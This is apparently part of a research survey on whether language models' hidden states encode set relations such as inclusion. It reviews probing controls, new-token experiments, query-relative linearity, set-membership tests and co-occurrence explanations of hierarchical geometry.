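No word in the example has the hidden state (0, 1). *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) argues that adding a direction to a model's hidden states normally gives a state that no prompt produces. Prompts are sequences of tokens, so one could list them all, and they produce only isolated points in a continuous space. Under assumptions that fit common models, an edited state almost surely matches none of those points exactly.

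The proof alone is a weak objection, because a change of one millionth would usually miss every point too, and such a change would be harmless if the later layers treat nearby states alike. The strength of the objection depends on whether the edited state is close to one that a prompt could produce, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Their experiments suggest that it may not be. In three small models, a token-by-token search recovered the original prompts from unedited states but failed at the first token for edited states, where the nearest candidates were far away. These edits suppressed refusals or added an "evil" persona, though, so the distance could be smaller for a direction such as "bird".

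A successful directional edit shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model moves its hidden states along that direction when it reads ordinary text. Patching in a complete vector from a real prompt avoids part of this problem, although the vector and the rest of the run may still form a combination that doesn't occur with ordinary text. For a directional edit, researchers could compare the edited state at "trout" with the state the model reaches after reading "In this story, trout are birds". If the two are close and lead to the same answers, the edit is more likely to reflect something the model does on its own.

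## How are artefacts of prompting ruled out?

Most of the hidden states in the experiments so far came from prompts, and a prompt can add information that the word under study doesn't carry by itself. Suppose a researcher asks a model questions like "Is a sparrow a bird?" for many pairs of words, fits a probe to the hidden state at the end of each question, and finds that it separates true pairs from false ones almost perfectly. The probe may be detecting a code for inclusion, or it may only be detecting the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to produce from that same state.

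### Five artefacts and their controls

| Artefact | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt names the category | After "Is a sparrow a bird?", the last hidden state contains information about "bird" that came from the question | Neutral contexts: take the vector for "sparrow" from text that does not mention birds |
| The probe reads the coming "yes" or "no" | It separates true pairs from false ones only because the model is about to answer | Balanced and negated questions: add "Is it wrong that a sparrow is a bird?" |
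| The template marks one class | True pairs read "a kind of bird", false pairs read "a type of fish" | Held-out templates: use each wording for both classes, and test on new wordings |
| The model prefers "yes" | It accepts "Is a sparrow a bird?" but also "Is a bird a sparrow?" | Swapped order: ask about each pair in both directions |
| Familiar words supply the answer | "Sparrow" and "bird" often occur together | Invented words |

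Neutral contexts are easy to arrange in a model that processes text from left to right. In "A sparrow is a bird", the state at "sparrow" contains nothing from "bird". Cowley and colleagues also checked the texts behind their vectors and found no numeric temperatures in the texts for water words and no water words in the texts for temperatures. However, the model may not need to compute the category in a neutral context, so a failed probe is weak evidence that it can't.

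Negated questions best test whether a probe detects inclusion or just the answer when the probe has not trained on them. A probe trained only on plain questions should do equally well on "Is it wrong that a sparrow is a bird?" if it detects inclusion, but should get nearly every negated question wrong if it detects the answer. Training on a mixture of plain and negated questions makes the test less decisive. The pair is related if either the answer is yes or the question is negated, but not both, and a linear probe that detects only those two features can still get up to 75% of a balanced set right.

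A bias toward answering "yes" is easy to miss if the relation holds for most test pairs. Keeping only the items a model answers correctly does not remove this bias, because a model that always answers "yes" is correct on every item where the relation holds.

Familiar words can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *SETLEXSEM CHALLENGE* (Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen, 2024) tested seven models on the union, intersection and differences of two sets. In some tests, one set held kinds of mammal and the other held kinds of vehicle. In others, half the words were swapped between the sets, so each set mixed the two. The right answer depends only on which words are in each set, but the models did better with unmixed sets than with random words, and failed in a distinctive way with the mixed ones.

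### New tokens in a frozen model

An invented word such as "daxable" still consists of familiar fragments. In *Out-of-Context Relational Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) avoid this by adding entirely new tokens to a model, a method they call out-of-context representation learning. The study has also appeared, with differences in the text, as *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*.

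Let ψ be the model, θ its original parameters, and ε₁, …, εₙ the embeddings of n new tokens. Training looks for the embeddings that minimise

Σ L(ψ_θ(x), y),

where the sum runs over the training questions x, y is the correct answer ("Yes" or "No"), and L is the model's usual training loss. The parameters θ stay frozen. Each new embedding starts as a random vector of about the same length as the existing ones, and gradient descent then adjusts it. For ten tokens in Llama-3-8B, this changes 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 numbers in a model with eight billion parameters.

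For proper subset, the training facts form two chains and one negative statement:

d₁ ⊂ d₂, d₂ ⊂ d₃, d₃ ⊂ d₄, d₄ ⊂ d₅
e₁ ⊂ e₂, e₂ ⊂ e₃, e₃ ⊂ e₄, e₄ ⊂ e₅
d₁ ⊄ e₅.

The negative statement, that d₁ is not a proper subset of e₅, implies that no d is a proper subset of any e. If d₃ were a proper subset of e₂, for example, then d₁ ⊂ d₃ ⊂ e₂ ⊂ e₅ would make d₁ a proper subset of e₅.

These nine facts are the minimal training set. Shaki and colleagues then test three properties that follow from the meaning of "proper subset":

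- **Irreflexivity:** d₁ is not a proper subset of itself.
- **Asymmetry:** d₂ is not a proper subset of d₁.
- **Transitivity:** d₁ is a proper subset of d₃.

The illustrative training set adds examples of the two properties not under test. For instance, a model tested on transitivity also trains on d₂ ⊄ d₁ and d₁ ⊄ d₁. Shaki and colleagues vary the wording of the questions and include negated questions that begin "Is it wrong that". They run each experiment ten times from different random embeddings and average the results.

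The study also covers equality and "smaller than". With minimal training, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 both averaged 0.45 accuracy across the three relations. This is above the 0.39 baseline, which comes from a model that labels statements true at the same rate as in the training data, but below the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, so Shaki and colleagues call the result inconclusive. With illustrative training, Llama reached 0.65 and Mistral 0.60, compared with a baseline of 0.49.

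The results for proper subset vary much more than these averages suggest. In the last two columns, the model has no new tokens, and its prompt states the facts about ordinary letters of the alphabet.

| Property | Llama, minimal | Mistral, minimal | Llama, illustrative | Mistral, illustrative | Llama, in context | Mistral, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreflexivity | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
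| Asymmetry | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.73 to 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Transitivity, 2 steps | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Transitivity, 3 steps | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Transitivity, 4 steps | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Negated questions control for a preference for the word "yes", but not for a tendency to treat every statement about the new tokens as true. With minimal training, Llama got 7% of the asymmetry questions right. If about half of the questions are negated, a model that always said "yes" would get about half of them right, so Llama mostly said "yes" to "Is d₂ a proper subset of d₁?" and "no" to "Is it wrong that d₂ is a proper subset of d₁?". It had learned that statements about the new tokens are true, and eight of the nine training facts are true. Only training on false statements can teach the model that some pairs are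 unrelated.

With the illustrative set, which provides false statements, Llama did better than both the baseline and chance on transitivity at every distance, and Mistral did so at two and four steps. Neither model clearly learned irreflexivity, where the baseline was 0.68.

### What the new vectors contain

In the illustrative setting, accuracy on asymmetry rose with the distance between the two tokens in a chain. For Llama, it rose from 0.65 for neighbours to 0.82, 0.89 and then 0.94 for the two ends. Shaki and colleagues found similar distance effects for "smaller than". They suggest that models compare noisy positions, which are easier to distinguish when they are far apart.

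Lexical memorisation is another possible explanation. In the training data for this test, d₅ is never the smaller set in a true statement, and d₁ is never the larger one. A model could therefore reject "d₅ is a proper subset of d₁" from either token alone. Tokens in the middle of a chain occur in both roles, so they are weaker cues. A test could remove this cue by joining the chains into longer ones and asking only about the middle tokens.

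The two chains are also too simple to distinguish inclusion from order. If all ten tokens lie on one line in the order e₁, …, e₅, d₁, …, d₅, and "is a proper subset of" means "comes earlier", then all nine facts hold. A single direction can therefore pass the test, even though it could not represent a branching hierarchy. Adding a set that contains both chains, and stating that neither chain contains the other, would rule out this solution.

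Shaki and colleagues used principal component analysis to project the learned vectors onto the directions in which they vary most. For "smaller than", the new tokens lay along a curve in numerical order, much like Llama's own embeddings for the numbers 0 to 99. For proper subset, each token lay to the right of the tokens that contain it. But the token that seems to be d₁ also lay to the right of e₅, although the training data include the statement that d₁ is not a subset of e₅. The horizontal position therefore seems to show how high a token is in its own chain rather than which sets contain it.

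These patterns appeared only after Shaki and colleagues averaged the vectors from all ten runs. In a single run, the random starting values probably hide the part that training adds. Averaging shrinks independent random parts by a factor of about three (√10) but keeps whatever the runs have in common. Across all the tests, the averaged vectors were about as accurate as the separate ones, which suggests the common part matters. The match was less close for subset, where, for example, Llama's accuracy on four-step transitivity with illustrative training fell from 0.68 to 0.33 after averaging.

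Shaki and colleagues report that new tokens beat in-context learning in most tests, but the prompts contained only the minimal facts, so the matching comparison is with tokens trained on only those facts. In that comparison, in-context learning did much better on irreflexivity and asymmetry and about equally well on transitivity. New tokens do better on subset only when they are trained on more facts than the prompts contain.

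The new tokens have no associations from pretraining, so success on unseen pairs cannot come from words that often occur together. But 40,960 adjustable numbers can easily store a few dozen yes-or-no facts, so training may store the answers in the vectors. Since the test pairs are new, the additional correct answers must partly reflect how the frozen layers respond to those vectors. This shows that the model can use some vectors as if they stood in a subset relation, but not that "sparrow" and "bird" have such vectors, because their embeddings were learned by predicting ordinary text, while gradient descent fitted the new ones to the correct answers.

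To connect the new tokens with ordinary words, one could check whether the direction from smaller to larger sets among the new tokens also runs from "sparrow" to "bird" to "animal". Repeating the training in a copy of the model with shuffled weights would show how much of the success depends on what the model had already learned.

### Linear for which question?

Even without artefacts, a linear classifier can answer one question from a set of vectors but not another. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate that is 1 for birds and another that is 1 for pets, and each is 0 otherwise. A threshold on the first coordinate answers "Is it a bird?", but no threshold on a linear score can answer "Is it a bird or a pet, but not both?", because that is an exclusive-or.

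Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, therefore define linearity relative to a query. Let s be a text, such as "A sparrow landed on the roof.", and q a question that follows it, such as "Does this mention a bird?". If f gives the model's final hidden state, the model represents q linearly when there are a matrix A and a vector a such that

f(s followed by q) = A f(s) + a

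for every text s. In the full definition, the equation has to hold only in a subspace that matters for the answers. A related condition concerns probing: a linear function of f(s), followed by a softmax, must give the same probabilities for the chosen answers as the model gives after reading the question.

This kind of linearity has an advantage over right angles between categories. As the discussion of inner products showed, an invertible matrix M can change a model's vectors, and the angles between them, without changing its predictions. If g(x) is the hidden state of such an altered model, with f(x) = M g(x) for every text x, substituting this into the equation gives

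g(s followed by q) = M⁻¹AM g(s) + M⁻¹a,

which is linear again. Marconato and colleagues prove a more general version: under certain conditions, either all models with the same predictions represent q linearly or none do. Right angles have no such protection. The conditions are necessary because parts of a vector that never affect the predictions can take any form.

A question can also be linear for a trivial reason. If q is "Whatever follows, reply with 42", the answer is the same for every text, and a probe with all its weights at zero reproduces it.

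Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested the probing condition on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For each sentence, they recorded the model's answer probabilities with the question in the prompt. They then trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the model's hidden state for the sentence alone. The probe therefore could not use the question's wording or signs of an upcoming "yes" answer.

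They measured the probe's fit to the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p̂(y)), where p is the model's probability for answer y and p̂ is the probe's. It is zero if the two agree exactly. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the probe gives it 60%, both prefer "yes", but the divergence is about 0.23. As a baseline, they trained the same probe after shuffling the hidden states among the sentences. The table gives results for the middle layer, where F1 measures agreement with the model's preferred answer.

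| Question about the sentence | Llama: shuffled F1 | Llama: probe F1 | Llama: shuffled KL | Llama: probe KL | Gemma: probe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which language? | 0.05 | 0.98 | 2.04 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Which tense? | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Fact or opinion? | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| True or false? | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

None of these questions is about a set-like relation, but the results show how much the choice of measure matters. On Llama, a support vector machine matched the preferred language as often as the new probe did, with an F1 of 0.98, but its divergence was 0.79, compared with 0.06 for the probe. The two would look equally good if a study reported only accuracy.

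The row for facts and opinions shows a different risk, that a linear probe can recover a model's answers without recovering the facts. Llama's answers had an F1 of 0.63 against the correct labels, slightly below the 0.64 for always giving the more common label. Yet the probe matched those answers with an F1 of 0.88, so they were linear in the hidden state although many were wrong.

Valer and colleagues detect trivial cases with a collapse score, 1 − H(average p) + average H(p), where H is the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model assigns 99% probability to "opinion" for every sentence, the two entropies are equal and the score is 1. If it assigns 100% probability to "fact" for half the sentences and to "opinion" for the other half, the score is 0. Gemma scored 0.91 on this question, so its probe had little variation to predict.

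Linearity also varied with the layer. Probes for language and tense already did well in early layers, while those for truth and opinion did best in the middle. The divergence often rose again towards the last layers. A negative result from one layer may therefore not hold for others.

Valer and colleagues then translated the question about language into Italian, Spanish and Chinese, and changed the answers to the question about truth from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No". In Llama's middle layer, F1 ranged from 0.90 (Italian) to 0.98 (English) for language and stayed at 0.93 or 0.94 for truth. Gemma was less stable, with an F1 of 0.51 to 0.65 for language. Its F1 for truth was 0.90 to 0.92 in the middle layer but varied more in earlier layers.

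But they fitted a separate probe to each wording, so the results show that a linear probe exists for each one, not that the same probe works for all of them. One could test whether it does by fitting a probe to the "True" and "False" answers and applying it unchanged to "Valid" and "Invalid".

The study also contains an unplanned example of a possible template effect. The older method, which derives a linear map from the model's Jacobian, needed a different prompt. With that prompt, Llama answered "False" to most questions about opinions, and Gemma named Arabic or Swahili for most sentences. Valer and colleagues suggest that the template may be the cause. The different prompts also make the two methods harder to compare, because each had to predict a different set of answers.

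### Questions about listed sets

Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, studied how far wording alone can change a model's answers about sets, using questions such as "Is apple an element of the set {pear, plum, apple, raspberry}?". The prompt contains everything needed for the answer, so a mistake cannot come from the model not knowing enough about fruit.

They used 22 sets of four items. Some were complete categories, such as the four suits of playing cards, some were related words or numbers, and some were unrelated. For the set {cherry, pear, melon, banana}, there were three kinds of question:

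- **A member:** is "melon" in the full set?
- **A removed member:** is "melon" in {cherry, pear, banana}?
- **An intruder:** is an unrelated word such as "attack" in the full set?

Hergert and colleagues tried every order of the items. They also varied the wording ("set" or "list", "element" or "string", "include" or "contain"), the quotation marks and brackets, and whether the set or the item came first. In two more families of prompts, they wrote the same questions as Python code. This gave about 8.7 million prompts for each of seven models, or 61 million in all.

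| Model | Accuracy | Wrongly accepts a removed member | Wrongly accepts an intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.67% | 5.72% | 4.36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.47% | 1.54% | 0.59% |
| Mistral 24B | 98.51% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.89% | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 98.83% | 0.59% | 0.19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.47% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.46% | 0.07% | 0.08% |

Five of the seven models accepted removed members more often than intruders, as one would expect if "melon" seems to belong among fruit even when it is not on the list. List length doesn't explain the difference, because the intruder questions have longer lists, and longer lists led to more errors in preliminary tests. But related words could also help, since all the models tended to make fewer errors on related sets than on unrelated ones in one family of natural-language prompts.

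About 70% of the questions have the answer "yes", so overall accuracy alone would hide a strong bias towards it. Not every model has this bias. Mistral almost never accepted a wrong item, so most of its errors were probably failures to accept a correct one.

Reordering the items could also change whether a model answered correctly. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered whether (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains "East", but got it wrong for (Hearts, Spades, Clubs). No template in the same family of natural-language prompts produced perfect answers on all seven models, and wording that helped one model could hurt another.

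Hergert and colleagues conclude that language models lack a crisp and robust concept of a set, but they examined only the models' answers, not their vectors. A model could clearly encode the list in its hidden states and still answer incorrectly. The high accuracy isn't evidence that a model encodes the list as a set either, since it only has to find an earlier token that matches "melon". Because the lists exist only in the prompt, the errors are weak evidence about the vectors for "sparrow" and "bird". The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may make fewer of these errors.

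If a probing study uses a model's answers as labels, the labels may change slightly with the wording of the prompt. Errors that favour related words are the most troublesome, because they make similarity look like set membership.

### A correlation of 0.62 compared with what?

A control also needs the right baseline. In their study of analogies, Cowley and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the pattern of steps among water words and the pattern among temperatures. Unrelated vectors would not give a correlation of zero, so zero is the wrong baseline for judging how strong this result is.

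Suppose the vectors for ice, warm water and hot water are perpendicular and of length 1. The steps from ice to warm and from ice to hot share a starting point, so they have a cosine of 0.5. The steps from ice to warm and from warm to hot have a cosine of −0.5, and two steps with no word in common have a cosine of 0. If the same is true of the temperature vectors, their steps have the same pattern of cosines. The correlation between the two domains would then be 1, even if the model represented no relation between water and temperature.

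To find the right baseline, Cowley and colleagues shuffled the words, so that "boiling water" might take the place of "snow", and computed the correlation again. Shuffling breaks the link between words and temperatures but leaves the shared endpoints in place. The resulting correlations, called the permutation null, averaged 0.31, and 95% of them were below 0.41. At most one of 5,000 shuffles gave a correlation as high as the true pairing's 0.62. By this test, the true pairing's correlation is not due to chance, but the average for shuffled pairings is about half as high.

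For Cowley and colleagues' other analogies, such as arguments and war, the 95% mark of the null was between 0.54 and 0.87, so a correlation of 0.5 would not have been distinguishable from chance. They also compared professions role by role, matching doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm. Only two of the ten pairs of professions exceeded their own null. The researchers suspect the professions are too similar to each other for the method to isolate the analogy.

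The same test could compare a hierarchy of animals with a hierarchy of tools, but the result would depend on how the researcher shuffles the words. If the shuffle can swap "animal" with "sparrow", a correlation above the null might show only that both hierarchies separate broad words from narrow ones. Shuffling words only within their own level keeps that separation in the null, so a higher correlation would have to come from how the words group under their categories.

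## Does the structure come from word statistics in the training text?

Shuffled baselines can show that a geometric pattern is not an accident of the method, but they don't explain how the model learned it. One possible explanation is word co-occurrence. Texts that mention sparrows often mention robins and less often mention dogs, and a model that compresses such regularities into vectors may form a hierarchy without learning any rule about categories.

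### A hierarchy from four words

Suppose that these numbers measure how strongly four words tend to occur together:

| | sparrow | robin | dog | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **sparrow** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **robin** | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **dog** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **cat** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. This matrix has four eigenvectors at right angles to each other:

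(1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 8
(1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 4
(1, −1, 0, 0), with eigenvalue 2
(0, 0, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 2.

The first eigenvector has the same value for every word. The second separates birds from mammals (the coarse split), and the last two separate sparrow from robin and dog from cat (the fine splits). If b is the matrix entry for two words in the same category and c is the entry for two words in different categories, the coarse split has eigenvalue 4 + b − 2c and the fine splits have eigenvalue 4 − b. The coarse split therefore comes before the fine splits whenever b is larger than c.

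Factorising the matrix means finding word vectors whose inner products equal its entries. To get them, scale each eigenvector to length 1, multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue, and read off one coordinate per eigenvector for each word:

sparrow = (√2, 1, 1, 0)
robin = (√2, 1, −1, 0)
dog = (√2, −1, 0, 1)
cat = (√2, −1, 0, −1).

The best two-dimensional approximation keeps the first two coordinates. Sparrow and robin then have the same vector, so the vectors still distinguish categories but not species.

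The right angles between categories appear too. The average of the two birds is (√2, 1, 0, 0) and the average of all four animals is (√2, 0, 0, 0). The difference between them is (0, 1, 0, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector.

The matrix does not record that a sparrow is a bird, though. Replacing "robin" with "nest" and "cat" with "leash" might leave the numbers, and therefore the vectors, much the same.

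### From distance in a tree to geometry

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend this idea to whole branches of WordNet. If R is how often two words occur near each other, divided by how often they would by chance, the entry for that pair is

M = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1).

M is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 when they never do. The theory assumes that M is positive, depends only on the number of steps between the two words in WordNet, and decreases with each step.

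On average, English Wikipedia fits this assumption well. The fitted curve is 1.967e^(−1.235d) for words d steps apart, which gives 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two and 0.05 at three. These values mean that the words occur together about 1.8, 1.2 and 1.05 times as often as they would by chance.

Nava and Wyart prove that, for a perfectly regular tree, each eigenvector can be chosen either to depend only on a word's depth in the tree or to separate the branches below a single word. For example, if organism is at the top, plant and animal are below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish are at the bottom, the first eigenvector has the same sign for every word. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate flower from tree and bird from fish. The proof uses symmetry. Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves all the distances unchanged, so the two branches' contributions to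 any word outside them cancel.

To test this, Nava and Wyart selected 11,735 WordNet nouns that are single tokens in Gemma 2B and have one clear sense. They sampled trees of 15 words and measured how much the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the real vectors overlaps with the predicted space. Both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors matched the theory clearly better than shuffled vectors did, even when the shuffle only moved words within one tree. This rules out the explanation that any 15 related words would fit.

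The Gemma result is more informative than the word2vec-style result because Gemma learned its vectors by predicting text rather than by fitting them to M. The word2vec-style vectors come directly from factorising M, so they mostly confirm that M has the assumed form.

Nava and Wyart also built artificial vectors from the fitted curve and the WordNet tree alone. When they applied Park and colleagues' method for category vectors, the difference between child and parent was again nearly perpendicular to the parent, and held-out members of a category scored higher than random words. The artificial vectors contain the hierarchy by construction, because their inner products depend on distance in WordNet. This result shows that the pattern can be produced just by making similarity fall with distance, but it doesn't show that Gemma acquired the pattern this way.

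### From word pairs to next-word prediction

A language model learns to predict the next word, so a theory about pairs of nearby words does not directly apply to it. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each entry records whether the word ever follows that context. "Sparrow" and "robin" have similar rows if they follow the same contexts, even if they never occur together.

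Their toy dataset has sentences of the form "The organism that grows roots is" followed by a plant or an animal. The main direction of the matrix separates plants from animals, and the second separates mammals from other animals. In a simplified model, they also show that training learns directions with larger singular values (the counterpart of eigenvalues for such a matrix) faster. Coarse distinctions have the largest singular values, so the model learns them first. But the theory assumes that the model can choose the vector for each context freely and that it has at least as many dimensions as words, whereas Gemma 2B has far fewer dimensions.

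### What the co-occurrence theory leaves open

The match is much weaker for hidden states, which most of the experiments on maps and interventions use, though it is still better than for shuffled vectors. Nava and Wyart took the hidden states from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and a small Llama model, with a single word such as "Animal" as the whole prompt. They did not try other layers or prompts, so the weak match may partly reflect those choices.

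The theory also leaves out ambiguous words. It gives every word a single parent, so it cannot represent Tweety as both a pet and a bird. Real branches of WordNet are irregular, and the proof does not cover them exactly. The theory describes averages, and individual word pairs at the same distance can occur together much more or less often than the curve predicts.

M has the same value whichever word comes first, so it is unclear how it could encode inclusion. Sparrow and animal are two steps apart, and so are bird and fish. The theory predicts an inner product of 0.17 for both pairs, although the first is a case of inclusion and the second of exclusion.

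Distance and depth together do distinguish them. In a tree, y contains x exactly when

distance(x, y) = depth(x) − depth(y).

If animal has depth 0, bird and fish have depth 1, and sparrow has depth 2, then sparrow and animal satisfy the rule because the distance between them (2) equals the difference in their depths (2 − 0). Bird and fish fail it because they are also 2 apart but have the same depth. In the idealised theory, some eigenvectors depend only on depth, so a linear probe can read depth from the vectors if they keep enough dimensions. Symmetric word counts can therefore contain the direction of inclusion. This information has to come from the branching, because reversing a simple chain of animal, bird and sparrow leaves every distance the same. Nava and Wyart do not test whether Gemma's vectors support this rule, and the theory does not explain why probes recovered asymmetric relations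 better than synonyms and antonyms.

A related theory suggests how word co-occurrence counts could help encode exclusion ("exactly one of two features"). *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) models each word as having several yes-or-no attributes that affect which words it occurs with. Some eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix correspond to single attributes, and others, with smaller eigenvalues, correspond to products of attributes. To detect exclusion, a linear probe needs a product direction in addition to the single-attribute ones. A model that keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues could lose that direction.

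### How often do the words have to occur together?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a link between word counts and the linear relational maps of Hernandez and colleagues. They used GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training texts are public. For 24 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument, they counted how often the subject and object occur in the same stretch of training text. For OLMo, they made these counts at eight points during training.

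They then estimated a map for each relation and measured its causality score. The correlation between this score and the logarithm of the average count was 0.82. The correlation was lower for the counts of subjects alone (0.66) and objects alone (0.59).

Scores averaged above 0.9 once the average count for a relation passed a threshold:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
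| OLMo 7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo 1B | 4,447 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the first two.) Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good linear maps at that point. The smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one, but Merullo and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about size from three models.

The thresholds apply to whole relations, so they do not mean that a model needs 2,000 texts about sparrows and birds. In another test, Merullo and colleagues tried to predict word counts from how well the linear maps worked. About 70% of the predictions for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count, but predictions for individual subject–object pairs were hardly better than guessing the average.

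A model can also answer correctly when the related words rarely occur together. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B named the correct constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included examples, but the causality score was 44%.

The study does not establish that frequency causes linearity, because Merullo and colleagues lacked the resources to retrain the models on altered text. Relations about countries, for example, have both high counts in the training text and good linear maps, but they may be easier to encode for other reasons.

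The study provides little evidence about set-like relations. The relation between a person and their occupation is close to set membership, since a physicist belongs to the set of physicists, but the study does not treat it separately. The relation between an object and its broader category appears only in an appendix, as one of eight "commonsense" relations. The correlation across these eight relations was 0.42. Merullo and colleagues suggest that counts may be a poor measure for such relations. A text can mention sparrows and birds without saying that sparrows are birds, and it can describe a historian's work without using the word "historian".

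### Does a statistical origin make the geometry a by-product?

One interpretation is that the geometry reflects only which words occur in similar texts, and that inclusion appears in it because birds happen to have a lot in common. The example with "nest" and "leash" and the right angles in the artificial vectors both support this view. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, show how little a model may learn from words that occur together. They trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each in ten wordings. The model then answered every simple question correctly, but only 38.8% of questions that combined two facts. It was also about as likely to produce "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is".

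A second version of the text gave the same facts indirectly. It listed several cities with a colour for each, then gave the capital's colour, so the true capital no longer occurred with the country more often than the other cities did. After training on this version, the model answered 92.5% of the two-fact questions correctly. The model had still learned everything from text, so "learned from statistics" covers much more than counts of word pairs.

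The other interpretation is that the origin of a structure does not establish what it encodes or whether the model uses it. This is logically correct. A tree's distances and depths determine inclusion whether they come from word counts or from a rule, and an attention head can select fruits with a direction that arose from co-occurrence. Nava and Wyart write that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, explains the circular arrangement of the months by word counts and adds that models use such geometry when they compute. But this interpretation only answers an objection and provides no evidence that the geometry encodes inclusion.

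### Pairs whose co-occurrence misleads

The best evidence would come from words that are similar to members of one category but belong to another. For example, suppose the dugong, a rare sea mammal, appears mostly in texts about fish and fishing.

| Test | If the vectors encode only similarity | If they also encode inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Dugong–mammal and dugong–fish | A probe prefers fish | A probe prefers mammal |
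| Sparrow–bird and sparrow–nest, matched for co-occurrence | A probe cannot separate them | A probe accepts only sparrow–bird |
| Moving "dugong" towards "mammal" | The model mentions more words associated with mammals | It also extends new facts about mammals to dugongs |

Choosing pairs that rarely occur together, or removing all sentences that contain both "sparrow" and "bird", would not decide between the two interpretations, because co-occurrence with other words can produce the same structure. Karkada and colleagues removed every count of two months occurring together and factorised the remaining counts into 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because the use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also depends on the season. Similarly, co-occurrence with "calf" and "milk" could place the word "dugong" among the mammals even if it never occurred with "mammal".

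A better baseline would be a set of vectors made by factorising counts of how often pairs of words occur together in the model's own training text. This is possible for OLMo, whose training text is public. If those vectors put the dugong among the fish and OLMo's vectors put it among the mammals, OLMo has learned something that the counts do not contain. Before making this comparison, the researcher should check that OLMo identifies the dugong as a mammal when asked.

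Researchers could also repeat the comparison at different points in training. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) did this for words in child-directed speech and matching tokens for things in the child's surroundings. At first, a thing's token helped the model predict the matching word mainly when the two had often occurred together. Later improvements were less closely correlated with these co-occurrence counts. If subset pairs showed the same change, the early hierarchy could result from similarity even if the later one did not.
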